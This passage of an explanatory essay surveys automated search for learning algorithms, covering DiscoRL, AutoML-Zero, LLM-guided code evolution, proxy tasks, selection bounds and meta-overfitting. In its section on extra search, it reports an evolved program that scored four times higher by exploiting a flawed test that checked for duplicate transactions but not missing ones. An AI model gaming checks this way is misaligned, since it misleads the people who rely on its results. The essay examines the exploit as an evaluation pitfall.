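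The exact combination in DiscoRL may still be new. DiscoRL passes the test of behaviour and, at large scale, that of performance. Other researchers have begun to use Disco103, with mixed results. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. In a cooperative cooking game, these agents worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with a standard method did. In a short navigation task, the team improved, but the Disco103 agent got worse when tested with its original partner. The result on independence is also mixed, because people designed the agents, the general form of the update and the training method, and supplied a conventional value estimate.

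The test of mechanism is still undecided because nobody can state what the predictions mean precisely enough to insert them into another algorithm, but researchers can change the rule and observe the effects. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) repeatedly reset the memory that Disco103 carries through an agent's lifetime while the agent learned Catch, a simple game. The intact rule worked with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size, but without its memory it worked only with normal or larger ones. The memory therefore seems to help the rule adjust to small rewards, and human-designed algorithms also have ways of adjusting to the size of rewards.

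Luo's second experiment shows that a higher score doesn't always mean a better way of adapting. After the controls in Catch were suddenly reversed, Disco103 scored 0.52 higher than DQN, but this was because DQN was still learning from a large store of experience gathered under the old controls. When the stores were the same size, DQN led by 0.09, and when they were emptied at the switch, it led by 0.32.

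### Why this is only partial evidence about programs

Meta-gradients work because a small change to a weight has a small, measurable effect on the result. A search over code can't move from multiplication to addition in small steps, so it usually has to make the whole change and test it. A meta-gradient also shows how to adjust every weight in the rule at once, while a program's fitness is a single score. Unlike program search, meta-gradient training makes good use of specialised chips because all the agents run the same rule.

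DiscoRL is therefore good evidence that update rules better than the published ones exist and that large-scale training can find one. But it is weak evidence that such rules can be written as short programs, or that evolution could reach them one instruction at a time. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the closest counterpart in program search, produced only the rediscovery and the minor variant of DQN described earlier.

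### What does extra search buy?

The best recent measurements of how much more search over code improves results come from searches guided by language models. They concern scheduling and geometry problems, not learning algorithms, but testing a solution to these problems takes so little compute that researchers can repeat a search many times. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three evolutionary strategies on five such problems. They ran each strategy 40 independent times on each problem, with 200 iterations per run, whereas most studies do one to three runs. They then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every number of runs and iterations.

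On the three scheduling and planning problems, every strategy reached its best expected score before iteration 200. The earliest were AdaEvolve, at iteration 40 on a problem of scheduling database transactions, and EvoX, at iteration 60 on a problem of managing servers. Both cases exaggerate how early returns diminish. AdaEvolve had found a way to cheat, which left little to improve, and EvoX's score hardly changed with more search (26.254 with one run, 26.256 with forty). In the other seven cases, the best expected score came between iterations 83 and 171.

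Rankings also changed with the number of runs. On a problem of sending data cheaply between data centres, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three strategies with one run and the highest with forty. Someone comparing them on a single run could therefore easily have picked the wrong one.

More search makes it more likely that the winning program is the one that best exploits a mistake in the test. The test on the transaction problem checked that a schedule listed no transaction twice, but not that it included them all. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this flaw. At that rate, a study with three runs would have a 14 per cent chance of finding it, and one with 40 runs would have an 87 per cent chance.

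The trick probably explains even AdaEvolve's lead in single runs, where it averaged 4,766 and EvoX averaged 4,255. If both cheating runs reached the top score of 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged only about 3,900.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal tested whether elaborate evolutionary systems are worth their complexity. They compared one, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. The first asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best, which matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the better ones, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. On ten harder optimisation problems, both simple methods won eight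 times. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a strictly sequential search can follow a poor path for too long, which would be a mild form of deception.

The space being searched mattered more than the method. On one problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and his co-authors then reformulated the problem by hand to include more functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The improvement from the new formulation was about 20 times as large as the improvement from search alone. But $20 is a small budget, and the methods had not always reached their limits. On a problem about packing spheres in 11 dimensions, none got beyond 438, while AlphaEvolve reached 593, probably with far more compute and expert knowledge.

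The team that found the scheduling cheat later questioned the usual practice of measuring compute by the number of candidate programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) instead counts tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. An evolutionary step used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because the model had to read earlier programs, while asking for a fresh program used only about 4,000 to 6,000. Comparisons with equal numbers of candidates had therefore given evolution about six times as much compute.

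When token use was equal and the cheating programs were removed, evolution led by 5 per cent or less in 11 of 15 cases and was slightly behind in one. It led by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem. In this problem, points are placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Editing a good solution to this problem kept producing better ones.

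These results are weaker evidence against evolution than they may appear. A lead of 4 per cent is large in circle packing, where researchers compete over differences of less than 0.2 per cent. The comparison also ended when the independent samples ran out, while evolution was still improving. The value of selection also depends on the task and the language model. With a different model, evolution's lead on the data-transfer problem rose to between 53 and 59 per cent.

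A simple calculation suggests why. A language model can make several correct changes in a single draft. If each of the four changes in the earlier example had an even chance, a fresh draft would contain all of them about once in 16 attempts. Selection, which finds them one at a time, would take about eight attempts, but each would cost six times as much, so independent sampling would be cheaper. If each change had a one in ten chance, sampling would need about 10,000 attempts and selection only 40, which would easily justify the extra cost per attempt. Selection is therefore most valuable for algorithms that a language model is unlikely to write unprompted, provided that each intermediate version scores better than the one before.

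## Do the chosen primitives decide what can be found?

A search can only find programs that its primitives and format can express, however much computing power it has. Allowing more primitives makes more programs possible, but it also gives the search many more useless ones to try.

The neural network that AutoML-Zero rediscovered is 14 instructions long. Increasing the number of available operations from 10 to 58 multiplies the number of programs of that length by 5.8^14, or about 5 × 10^10. If none of the added programs are good, the fraction of good programs falls by the same factor, and a blind search that used to take one second takes about 1,500 years. Real and colleagues made a similar increase when they moved from the restricted search for the network to the search on photographs. For the network's 11 instructions in Predict and Learn, the added operations multiply the number of programs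 by 5.5 × 10^10.

Adding one operation to AutoML-Zero's 65 increases the number of 14-instruction programs by only 24 per cent. If the new operation replaces two instructions in the network, the network shrinks to 13 instructions. With the 65,000 forms per instruction assumed earlier, the search then has about 53,000 times fewer programs to try. A researcher who knows which operation is missing can therefore make the search far easier, but that knowledge usually comes from existing algorithms. Real and colleagues warn that human-designed components bias a search towards human-designed algorithms.

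### What AutoML-Zero's format leaves out

Real and colleagues chose their primitives for simplicity, yet some suit neural networks very well. One is the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The rediscovered network needs this function for its gradient because it is the slope of max(0, x). The researchers had excluded derivatives, but the search could get this one with a single instruction.

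The software also supplies part of the classifier for tasks with two classes. After Predict runs, the software converts the output into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−output)), so an output of 2 becomes 0.88. If the correct label is 1, the error is 0.12, and multiplying this error by the input gives the exact gradient step for logistic regression, a standard classifier. Without the conversion, the search would have had to find the probability formula or a substitute.

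Other choices rule out whole techniques. Batch normalisation, which makes deep networks easier to train, rescales the values inside a network using their mean and spread across a group of examples. AutoML-Zero's programs handle one example at a time, so they could at best approximate this by keeping running averages over earlier examples.

The programs also have no loops or function calls, so the search must discover each layer of a network separately. Adding a third layer to the rediscovered network takes about nine instructions: one to initialise the new weights, two to use them and six to train them. Each instruction can take 65,000 forms, so nine more multiply the number of possible programs by about 10^43, even though the new layer works just like the one before it. Memory also limits the number of layers. In the search on photographs, programs had room for three matrices, which is enough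 for two layers' weights and the calculation of their updates, but not for a standard four-layer network.

The format also cannot express convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Convolution would hardly have helped on the proxy tasks anyway, because the researchers compressed each photograph by multiplying its 3,072 numbers by a random matrix. Each number in the compressed version was a mixture of the whole image, so neighbouring numbers no longer came from neighbouring parts of the picture.

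Even the division into Setup, Predict and Learn helps the search substantially, because it fixes the order in which a program makes a prediction, receives the right answer and updates itself. It also rules out some simple methods. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, has to store all the training examples, because it gives a new example the label of the most similar ones. The search used at least 800 examples for each task, more than a program's memory could hold at any of the image sizes. A time limit ruled out more methods, since the software stopped any program that ran four times as long as a plain neural network.

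These restrictions kept the search computationally feasible, and Real and colleagues acknowledge that their format has an implicit bias. But because of the restrictions, the lack of new principles in AutoML-Zero's results is weak evidence that none exist.

### When people supply the layers

At the other extreme, researchers in neural architecture search have built features of hand-crafted networks into the search space, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). Many methods search only for a small block, called a cell, and build the whole network from copies of it, which makes the search space far smaller.

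Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much the search method matters in such a space. One task was to design a cell for a network that predicts the next word in a text. The cell had eight nodes, each of which took its input from an earlier node and applied one of four standard functions, so there were 8! × 4^8, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells. Li and Talwalkar drew cells at random and reduced the computation needed to score them, either by stopping the training of weaker candidates early or by having all candidates share a single set of trained weights. They compared both approaches with DARTS, a leading method that uses gradients to choose the architecture, using a similar amount of computation.

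| Method | Text (perplexity) | CIFAR-10 images (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| Designed by people | 54.4 | 2.56% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower figures are better in both columns. Random search with shared weights did slightly better than DARTS on text and slightly worse on images. These small differences mean little, because a repeat of the text search with different random numbers scored 56.5. The networks designed by people did best, but the one for text used an extra technique and the one for images was at least six times as large. Random search looked much weaker in earlier studies, which tried only between 1 and 24 designs. With early stopping, Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300 on text and 700 on images.

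A random sample of 300 designs has a 95 per cent chance of including one from the best 1 per cent. In AutoML-Zero's space, 300 random programs would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of including an acceptable one, even for linear regression. The tie between random search and DARTS could partly reflect noisy scores, which make it hard for any method to pick the best design. But the random designs were also good in absolute terms, which suggests that people had already made much of the discovery when they defined the cells.

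Hints in a prompt can narrow a language-model-guided search in a similar way. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni et al.) ran ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with its default prompt, which included advice such as placing circles at the corners and edges, but in only one of three with most of that advice removed. Three runs per prompt are too few to measure the effect precisely, but they show how easily the effect of hints could be mistaken for a difference between search methods.

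### An optimiser made from seven terms

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025) used a particularly small set of primitives to search for optimisers. Each candidate was a weighted sum of up to four terms from a list of seven: the raw gradient, its sign, a version scaled to unit size, two forms of momentum, and the scaled steps used by RMSProp and Adam. Evolution could also change the numerical settings and turn on or off standard features such as a learning rate that falls during training. The first population of 50 included Adam and three other known optimisers, and the search ran for 50 generations, which took about 13 hours on one graphics processor.

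The best rule changes each weight by

−rate × (0.73 × sign of gradient + 3.63 × Adam's step)

The new rule's average score on three small image tasks was 0.895, compared with 0.872 for Adam. The score was accuracy plus a small bonus for low training error. On CIFAR-10, the hardest task, the new rule scored 0.697 and Adam scored 0.647.

The vocabulary completely determined the form of this result. Ignoring the numbers and switches, seven terms allow only 98 combinations of up to four, so the search had time to try each one about 25 times. It did not determine that the sign and Adam's step would win, or that the best version would leave out Adam's usual correction for averages that start at zero. The sign of the gradient was on the list from the start, though Marfinetz sees its presence in the result as independent support for Lion, which also uses signs. The search could not have found Lion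 itself, because the format could not take the sign of a blend of gradients.

It is also unclear whether the combination of terms explains the gain. When a gradient keeps pointing the same way, Adam's step is close to 1 before scaling by the learning rate, so the new rule moves a weight by about 4.36 times its learning rate of 0.0012, roughly five times as far as Adam does at its usual rate of 0.001. Marfinetz does not report tuning Adam's rate or giving Adam the same schedule, so larger steps and a better schedule may explain much of the gain. The search also selected rules by their accuracy on the same test images used in the final comparison. Marfinetz acknowledges that this was a single run with small networks and no comparison with Lion.

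### Can a search build its own primitives?

If people's choice of primitives is the problem, a search might invent better ones. John Koza introduced a method for this in the 1990s, called automatically defined functions. Each program in the population has a main part and one or more subroutines, and evolution changes all of them. In *Simultaneous Discovery of Reusable Detectors and Subroutines Using Genetic Programming*, Koza reported that this halved the computation needed for one problem.

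Parity shows why subroutines help. For two inputs a and b, the function that reports whether exactly one of them is on takes three operations:

(a OR b) AND (a NAND b)

The formula for the parity of two inputs uses each input twice. A program without subroutines must therefore write out every intermediate result twice, so computing the parity of five inputs with this formula takes 27 operations. If the formula is stored as a subroutine, three operations and four calls are enough.

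The subroutine makes the solution shorter, but incomplete parity functions still score no better than chance, so the search still needs many evaluations. Aler, Camacho and Moscardini (2004), in *The Effects of Transfer of Global Improvements in Genetic Programming*, cite Koza's estimates of 464,000 program evaluations for five inputs and 1,344,000 for six, both with subroutines. They ran Koza's method 200 times on ten inputs, with a smaller population than Koza's, and never found a solution. Koza also observed that subroutines save effort only on problems above a certain difficulty, because the search has to find the subroutines as well as the main program.

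Even when programs can define their own primitives, the starting set can greatly affect search time. *Modularity in Genetic Programming* (Woodward, 2003) proves that the size of the smallest solution, including its subroutines, is then the same for any set of primitives, up to an additive constant, because one set's primitives can be defined as subroutines in terms of the other's, and those definitions have a fixed length. But in a blind search, each extra instruction multiplies the search time. With 65,000 possible forms per instruction, definitions that take ten extra instructions make the search about 10^48 times longer. The theorem also requires that each set can express the other, so it doesn't apply to techniques that a format rules out altogether.

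Library learning goes further by carrying subroutines over from one task to the next. The best-known system is the subject of Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*. It works in cycles with three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, trying the most probable ones first.
2. It rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms to expose shared pieces of code, and adds a piece to the library if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
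3. It makes up new tasks by running random programs built from the library, and trains a neural network on these and the earlier solutions to predict which code a task needs.

Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of the search as roughly breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step and depth is the length of the program. In one experiment, DreamCoder learned to pick out certain items from a list, then to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort. The sorting program needs five calls to the library, but 32 calls when written in the original primitives. If there were 20 primitives and the library added another 20, the breadth would double, but the number of programs to consider would still fall from 20^32, about 4 × 10^41, to 40^5, about 10^8.

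Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of new text-editing problems within ten minutes each, and afterwards it solved 79.6 per cent. Starting from arithmetic and a few general operations on lists, it learned 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities by first building the basics of vector algebra. These were all rediscoveries, and the tasks came with exact examples of the right answer, whereas a search for learning algorithms relies on noisy scores.

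A library can only store what a search has already found. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026) describes a simple version in which each program that solves a task is added to the primitives, much as Schmidhuber's problem solver stored its solutions. Until the first success, the library is empty and the search is as slow as it would be without one. DreamCoder got started because some of its tasks had short solutions. In a search for learning algorithms, linear regression could be such a task, and the update rule found for it might then help with neural networks. But if an unknown algorithm depends on a component that doesn't improve any simpler learner, that component will never enter the library.

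No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to grow a library in this way while searching for learning algorithms. Kelly and colleagues came nearest with their work on robot controllers, but their subroutines could not call one another, so the search could not build the layers of concepts that DreamCoder relied on. More recent research has mostly applied library learning to other problems. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) lists several successors to DreamCoder, including LILO, in which a language model helps propose programs.

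*Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery* (2026) directly compares a learned library with a human-made one in a search for programs that generate video game levels. The human-made library shortened the best programs far more. It reduced their average length from about 370 lines to 160, while the learned library reduced it to 296. With both libraries, the average was 173. Shorter programs are easier to find, though not necessarily better.

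Ellis and colleagues reached a similar view of their own system, DreamCoder. When they gave it only a minimal set of primitives from 1959, it needed about a year of processor time to reconstruct standard tools for working with lists. They concluded that learning this much from so few primitives was unlikely to be the best route to AI, and recommended starting with richer components that people already know are useful.

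## Can cheap tests pick out a good learning algorithm?

A search has to score each candidate learning algorithm by training a model with it, and the time this takes limits how many programs the search can try. AutoML-Zero could try a trillion programs or more in a single run because each took less than a thousandth of a second to score. If each had needed 20 minutes, as some candidates did in the search that found Lion, the same processor time would have been enough for only 3.6 million. Even for linear regression, only one program in ten million was acceptable, so a blind search of that size would find none about 70 per cent of the time.

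Researchers therefore score candidates on proxy tasks, which take little compute because the training is short, the dataset small or the model tiny. The winner may then do worse than expected on the real task, either because it was lucky on the particular tasks in the search or because the proxy rewards something the real task doesn't.

### What short and small tests hide

Early stopping saves time by abandoning programs that do badly at the start of training, but the best algorithm is not always the one that improves fastest at first. Suppose every trip in the taxi example is 1 km long, and fares have a mean of £2 and a standard deviation of £1. The weight w starts at 0 and should end at 2. The table gives the average squared error in w for two learning rates.

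| Learning rate | After 5 trips | After 50 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.05 |

The higher rate reaches the right region within a few trips, but each unusual fare pushes it away again. The lower rate is slower but ends up much closer. A search that dropped candidates that looked weak after five trips would discard the better one.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in language models in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They warn that comparisons made partway through training can be misleading, because two optimisers can swap ranks later, when the learning rate falls.

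Training on less data can also hide a good design. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to photographs. When they trained it on about 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When they trained it on 300 million, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks. A search that used the smaller dataset as its proxy would have rejected the transformer.

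Small datasets also favour techniques suited to scarce data. For example, AutoML-Zero evolved noise injection only when it had few examples. Such techniques are useful only if the real task is also short of data.

Some problems and benefits appear only in large models, so tests on small ones miss them. Batch normalisation, for example, is most useful in deep networks, so a search that scores shallow networks may discard it.

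Testing one component by itself is another kind of proxy. AI agents can now write fast kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics chip. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports that the FastKernels benchmark tested such kernels inside the larger systems they were meant to speed up. Kernels that were several times faster alone made the whole system at most 1.25 times faster. For example, if a kernel takes a quarter of the running time, making it five times faster makes the whole system 1.25 times faster.

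In *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for AI agents that search for machine learning solutions. A weak proxy promotes candidates that look good early and fail later, while a strong one takes too many resources to use on every candidate.

### How much of a winning score is luck?

A search that tries enough programs can pick the wrong one even if its proxy is perfectly realistic. Suppose that 10^13 worthless programs each have an even chance of passing any given task. With ten tasks, one program in 1,024 passes them all, so about ten billion get perfect scores. It takes 43 tasks to bring the expected number down to about one.

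A standard bound makes this more general. Let each program's score on a task lie between 0 and 1, and let its true score be its average over all tasks of the same kind. The search sees only the average over D independent tasks. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that, for one program, the two averages differ by ε or more with a probability of at most

2 × e^(−2Dε²)

With N programs, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most N times as large. Setting 2N × e^(−2Dε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

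ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2D) )

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every program's search score is within this bound of its true score. With N = 10^13 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 33.6. For ten tasks, the bound is √(33.6/20), or about 1.3, which is useless because scores range from 0 to 1. For 1,000 tasks, it is 0.13.

The formula assumes that the N programs were fixed before anyone saw the scores. Evolution chooses later programs based on earlier scores, so a strict calculation has to count every program the search could have tried. The last column of the table does this, using the earlier estimate of roughly 10^67 programs of 14 instructions.

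| Tasks | 30,000 programs | 10^13 programs | 10^67 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 1.30 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The number of programs affects the bound little because it appears inside a logarithm. The number of tasks affects it more, but halving the bound takes four times as many tasks. AutoML-Zero's best program beat the two-layer network by 1.84 percentage points. With 10^13 programs, reducing the bound to 1.84 points would take about 50,000 independent tasks.

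Real and colleagues scored each program on between one and ten tasks, too few for the bound to guarantee anything. The tasks also weren't independent, because 36 pairs drawn from ten classes of photograph must share classes. Yet in 13 of 20 runs, the winning program beat the network on pairs the search had never used. The real gaps must have been far smaller than the bound, and there are several likely reasons.

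Most importantly, the bound allows for scores that swing between 0 and 1 from task to task. If a program's scores follow a bell curve and typically differ from their average by only 0.05, the same calculation for ten tasks and 10^13 programs gives 0.13 instead of 1.3. Similar programs also tend to get chance boosts on the same tasks. An easy pair of classes raises the scores of both a parent and its mutated copy, so it has little effect on which of them scores higher. Duplicates reduce the number of different programs, but this helps only slightly because the bound depends on the logarithm of that number.

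AutoML-Zero's design gave some protection as well, because a program could spread widely only if it did well on both photographs and handwritten digits.

The bound accounts only for luck. It assumes that the search tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter, so it doesn't show how well a program tested on compressed images will work on full-size ones, or how well a program tested on a small model will work on a large one.

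### When an expression stands in for a constant

That move caused problems for the evolved programs mentioned earlier, which set the learning rate with an expression that suited only the search tasks. Real and colleagues call this hyperparameter coupling. A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust. In their example, a program calculates a setting as v · v, the sum of the squared entries of a vector v.

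To see how this can fail, suppose v has one entry for each input and every entry is 0.1. With 16 inputs, v · v is 16 × 0.01 = 0.16, a reasonable learning rate. With the 3,072 inputs of a full-size image, it is 30.72. In the taxi example, an update after a 1 km trip multiplies the remaining error by one minus the learning rate. A rate of 0.16 reduces an error of £2 to £1.68. A rate of 30.72 turns it into an error of more than £59 in the opposite direction, and the next update makes the error about 30 times larger.

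A search doesn't penalize such expressions, because v · v and the constant 0.16 earn the same score on the proxy tasks, and evolution may happen to find v · v first. Searching at several image sizes at once, as AutoML-Zero did, should expose the worst cases, but the largest images in its search still had only 256 inputs.

The usual remedy for a badly chosen setting is to tune it again on the new task. Real and colleagues found that tuning every constant in a program was not enough, because a coupled setting is computed by an expression rather than stored as a constant. Replacing these expressions by hand was time-consuming, and they suggest that future work could automate it.

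Coupling also makes good algorithms harder to find. A search always scores an update rule together with particular settings, so a better rule with a poor learning rate can score lower than a worse rule whose learning rate happens to suit the proxy.

### Four games for the search, fourteen for the test

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest recent measurement of meta-overfitting. The study used AlphaEvolve to search for algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. The games were small enough to calculate every score exactly, and the algorithms involved no randomness, so noise can't explain any difference between the training and test results.

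The search started from a version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that plays against itself over many iterations. In each situation, it records the regret for every action, meaning how much better it would have done by choosing that action. It then plays each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret. If the accumulated regrets for three actions are 3, 1 and −2, it plays the first three-quarters of the time, the second one-quarter and the third never. Its final strategy is an average of its strategies over the iterations.

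AlphaEvolve could rewrite three parts of the algorithm: how it accumulates regrets, how it uses them to choose the next strategy, and how it averages the strategies. Fitness was based on exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply to the others. Lower exploitability is better, and it is zero at an equilibrium. The search used four games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, Goofspiel with four cards, and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. Li and colleagues then tested the resulting algorithm on 14 other games.

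The winning program, VAD-CFR, beat all seven human-designed algorithms on 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three on all 18. The researchers removed its five notable features one at a time. The table gives the resulting change in score, with the corresponding multiple of exploitability in brackets. A change of −1 means exploitability became ten times as high.

| Change to VAD-CFR | Training games | Test games |
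|---|---|---|
| Without volatility tracking | −0.842 (7 times) | −0.029 (1.07 times) |
| Without regret boosting | −0.954 (9 times) | −0.204 (1.6 times) |
| Without prediction | −7.029 (11 million times) | −0.905 (8 times) |
| Without asymmetric discounting | −4.192 (16,000 times) | −1.065 (12 times) |
| Without the delayed start | −5.256 (180,000 times) | −2.003 (100 times) |
| Simplified version, WOP-CFR | −0.802 (6 times) | +0.119 (0.76 times) |

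Volatility tracking, which gave the algorithm its name, cut its exploitability by a factor of seven on the training games but had little effect on the test games. Li and colleagues also call the effect of regret boosting on the test games marginal, though removing it alone raised exploitability by about 60 per cent.

The simplified version leaves out both features and keeps the other three. It discounts negative regrets quickly, so an action that once did badly can be chosen again. By iteration 100, each update keeps 99.9 per cent of a positive regret but only 39 per cent of a negative one. It also counts the latest regret a second time, as a prediction of the next one, and it leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average because early strategies are poor. The simplified version was about six times as exploitable as the full algorithm on the training games, but 24 per cent less exploitable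 on the test games.

A second search gave a similar result on a smaller scale. It looked for ways to choose the mixture of opponents that a new strategy trains against in a method called PSRO. The winning program blended two kinds of strategy and used a schedule to change the blend over time. Both features helped very slightly on the training games, but removing either one lowered exploitability on the test games by about 4 per cent. A simpler version, PM-PSRO, lowered it by about 13 per cent.

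In both searches, selection had added complications that helped mostly or only on the search games. The harm was modest, though, because VAD-CFR was still a strong algorithm on games outside the search. Four games are too few for the selection bound to guarantee anything, so the winner could have been worthless on new games, but VAD-CFR did much better than that.

The figures have weaknesses. Each score is an average over the middle half of the games, so with four training games it depends on only two of them. Three families of games appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than it sounds. Each algorithm also came from a single run of AlphaEvolve. The researchers consulted the test games when deciding which features mattered, so the simplified versions' results on those games probably look a little better than they should. For PSRO, they checked both versions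 on thousands of randomly generated games, and both beat all the human-designed methods.

The 500-iteration delay before averaging could be a case of hyperparameter coupling, since Li and colleagues scored every version of CFR after exactly 1,000 iterations. A run of 400 iterations would end before the averaging began, and a much longer one might need a different delay. Someone would have to test the algorithm at other run lengths to find out whether a delay of 500 iterations works well in general or whether the useful rule is to leave the first half of the run out of the average.

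### Do small-scale winners survive at large scale?

Moving from four small games to slightly larger ones is a smaller jump than people want a new optimiser to make. A search might score an optimiser on a model that trains in minutes, but people want to use it on models that train for weeks. The best evidence on whether good results carry over to larger models comes from optimisers that people designed.

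Wen and colleagues compared ten optimisers on language models with between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), carefully tuning each one's settings. The fastest, including one called Muon, treat the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of adjusting them one by one. These optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

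They also found that tuning had distorted earlier comparisons. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for AdamW made it up to twice as fast on a small model. Earlier papers claimed that their optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, so a poorly tuned baseline could account for all of a claimed gain. A search that compares its candidates with such a baseline will produce apparent improvements that disappear once the baseline is tuned properly.

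Others have found larger gains at scale. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Liu, Su and colleagues reported that Muon needed only about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same quality, and they used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters. But they first had to make two changes. The original version learned faster at the start, but some of the weights then grew too large, and its advantage faded over long training runs. Adding weight decay fixed this. They also had to adjust the size of the updates for matrices of different shapes. Short runs on small models had given little sign that either change was necessary.

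The two studies disagree about the size of Muon's advantage, but in both it stayed ahead of AdamW at the largest size tested. This is encouraging for program search, which needs a proxy to rank candidates correctly but not to predict how large the gain will be. But a late improvement to an already good optimiser may be worth only a few per cent, and differences that small reverse most easily when the scale changes.

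### Better proxies, or none

One response is to test programs in stages. Chen and colleagues, whose search produced Lion, checked promising programs on a task ten times as large as the proxy. Only programs that beat the baseline there went on to a task 100 times as large as the proxy. If a search tests 30,000 programs using one unit of compute each, then retests the best 100 using ten units each and the best ten using 100 units each, it uses 32,000 units in total. Testing every program at the largest size would take three million. Testing in stages removes programs that fail at scale, but it cannot recover programs that do badly on the first test and would have succeeded later, as the image transformer would have.

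Researchers can also make a small model behave more like a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues worked out how to scale learning rates and starting weights with a network's width so that the best settings stay roughly the same. They tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used only 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model once. Their method applies to the settings of known optimisers. If a search produced an unfamiliar update rule, someone would have to work out how that rule's settings change with size.

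Baskaran and colleagues propose a proxy that adapts during the search and is separate from the candidates. The separation matters because results can't be compared when agents define their own tests. However, a program can still cheat by exploiting a flaw in a shared test, as the winner of the scheduling problem did.

A more radical response is to give up the proxy and adapt the algorithm during the training run that matters. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes OPAL, a system in which an AI agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 watches the training and rewrites the optimiser's source code as it proceeds. OPAL carries nothing over from earlier runs. The agent can give each group of weights its own update rule and react to a stall or a sudden rise in the error.

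The intended user is someone with a new model or dataset who can do only one serious training run. To imitate this, Bai and colleagues took a small language model for which many people had tuned optimisers, then either used Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text or cut the number of words per update to a quarter. In each case, OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes from the original task. They also tried OPAL on models with standard recipes. Lower figures are better throughout this table.

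| Task | Fixed recipe | OPAL |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic text, standard recipe (bits per sentence) | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Amharic text, best learning rate (bits per sentence) | 80.89 | 80.73 |
| Images, LightningDiT-XL/1 (FID) | 2.18 | 1.83 |
| Images, RAEv2-B (FID) | 3.39 | 3.19 |

FID measures the statistical difference between a set of generated images and real ones. The LightningDiT figures are for images generated with guidance, a common way of improving quality.

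The Amharic results suggest that much of OPAL's advantage comes from tuning. Trying several learning rates improved the standard recipe's score by 2.59 bits, slightly more than OPAL's 2.37. When OPAL started from the better learning rate, it gained only another 0.16 bits, or 0.2 per cent, which could easily be chance. The image results may have a similar explanation, since Bai and colleagues note that researchers in that field don't usually search for good optimiser settings. But OPAL needed only one training run, while trying several learning rates takes several runs.

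OPAL avoids the gap between proxy and real task, and selection by luck is hardly a problem because it doesn't choose among thousands of finished programs. But it doesn't produce a general learning algorithm. If the agent wrote a good new update rule while training on Amharic, somebody would have to extract it and try it on other tasks, most likely small ones at first.

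## Do language models raise the ceiling, or bring in what people already know?

In OPAL, a language model writes the new update rules, and most recent searches for algorithms also use one to generate candidate programs. Because the model was trained on a large amount of published code and research, it can propose a sensible learning algorithm where a random mutation would usually produce a useless one. But when such a search returns a good algorithm, that algorithm or its main ideas may already have been in the training data.

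### One cycle of FunSearch

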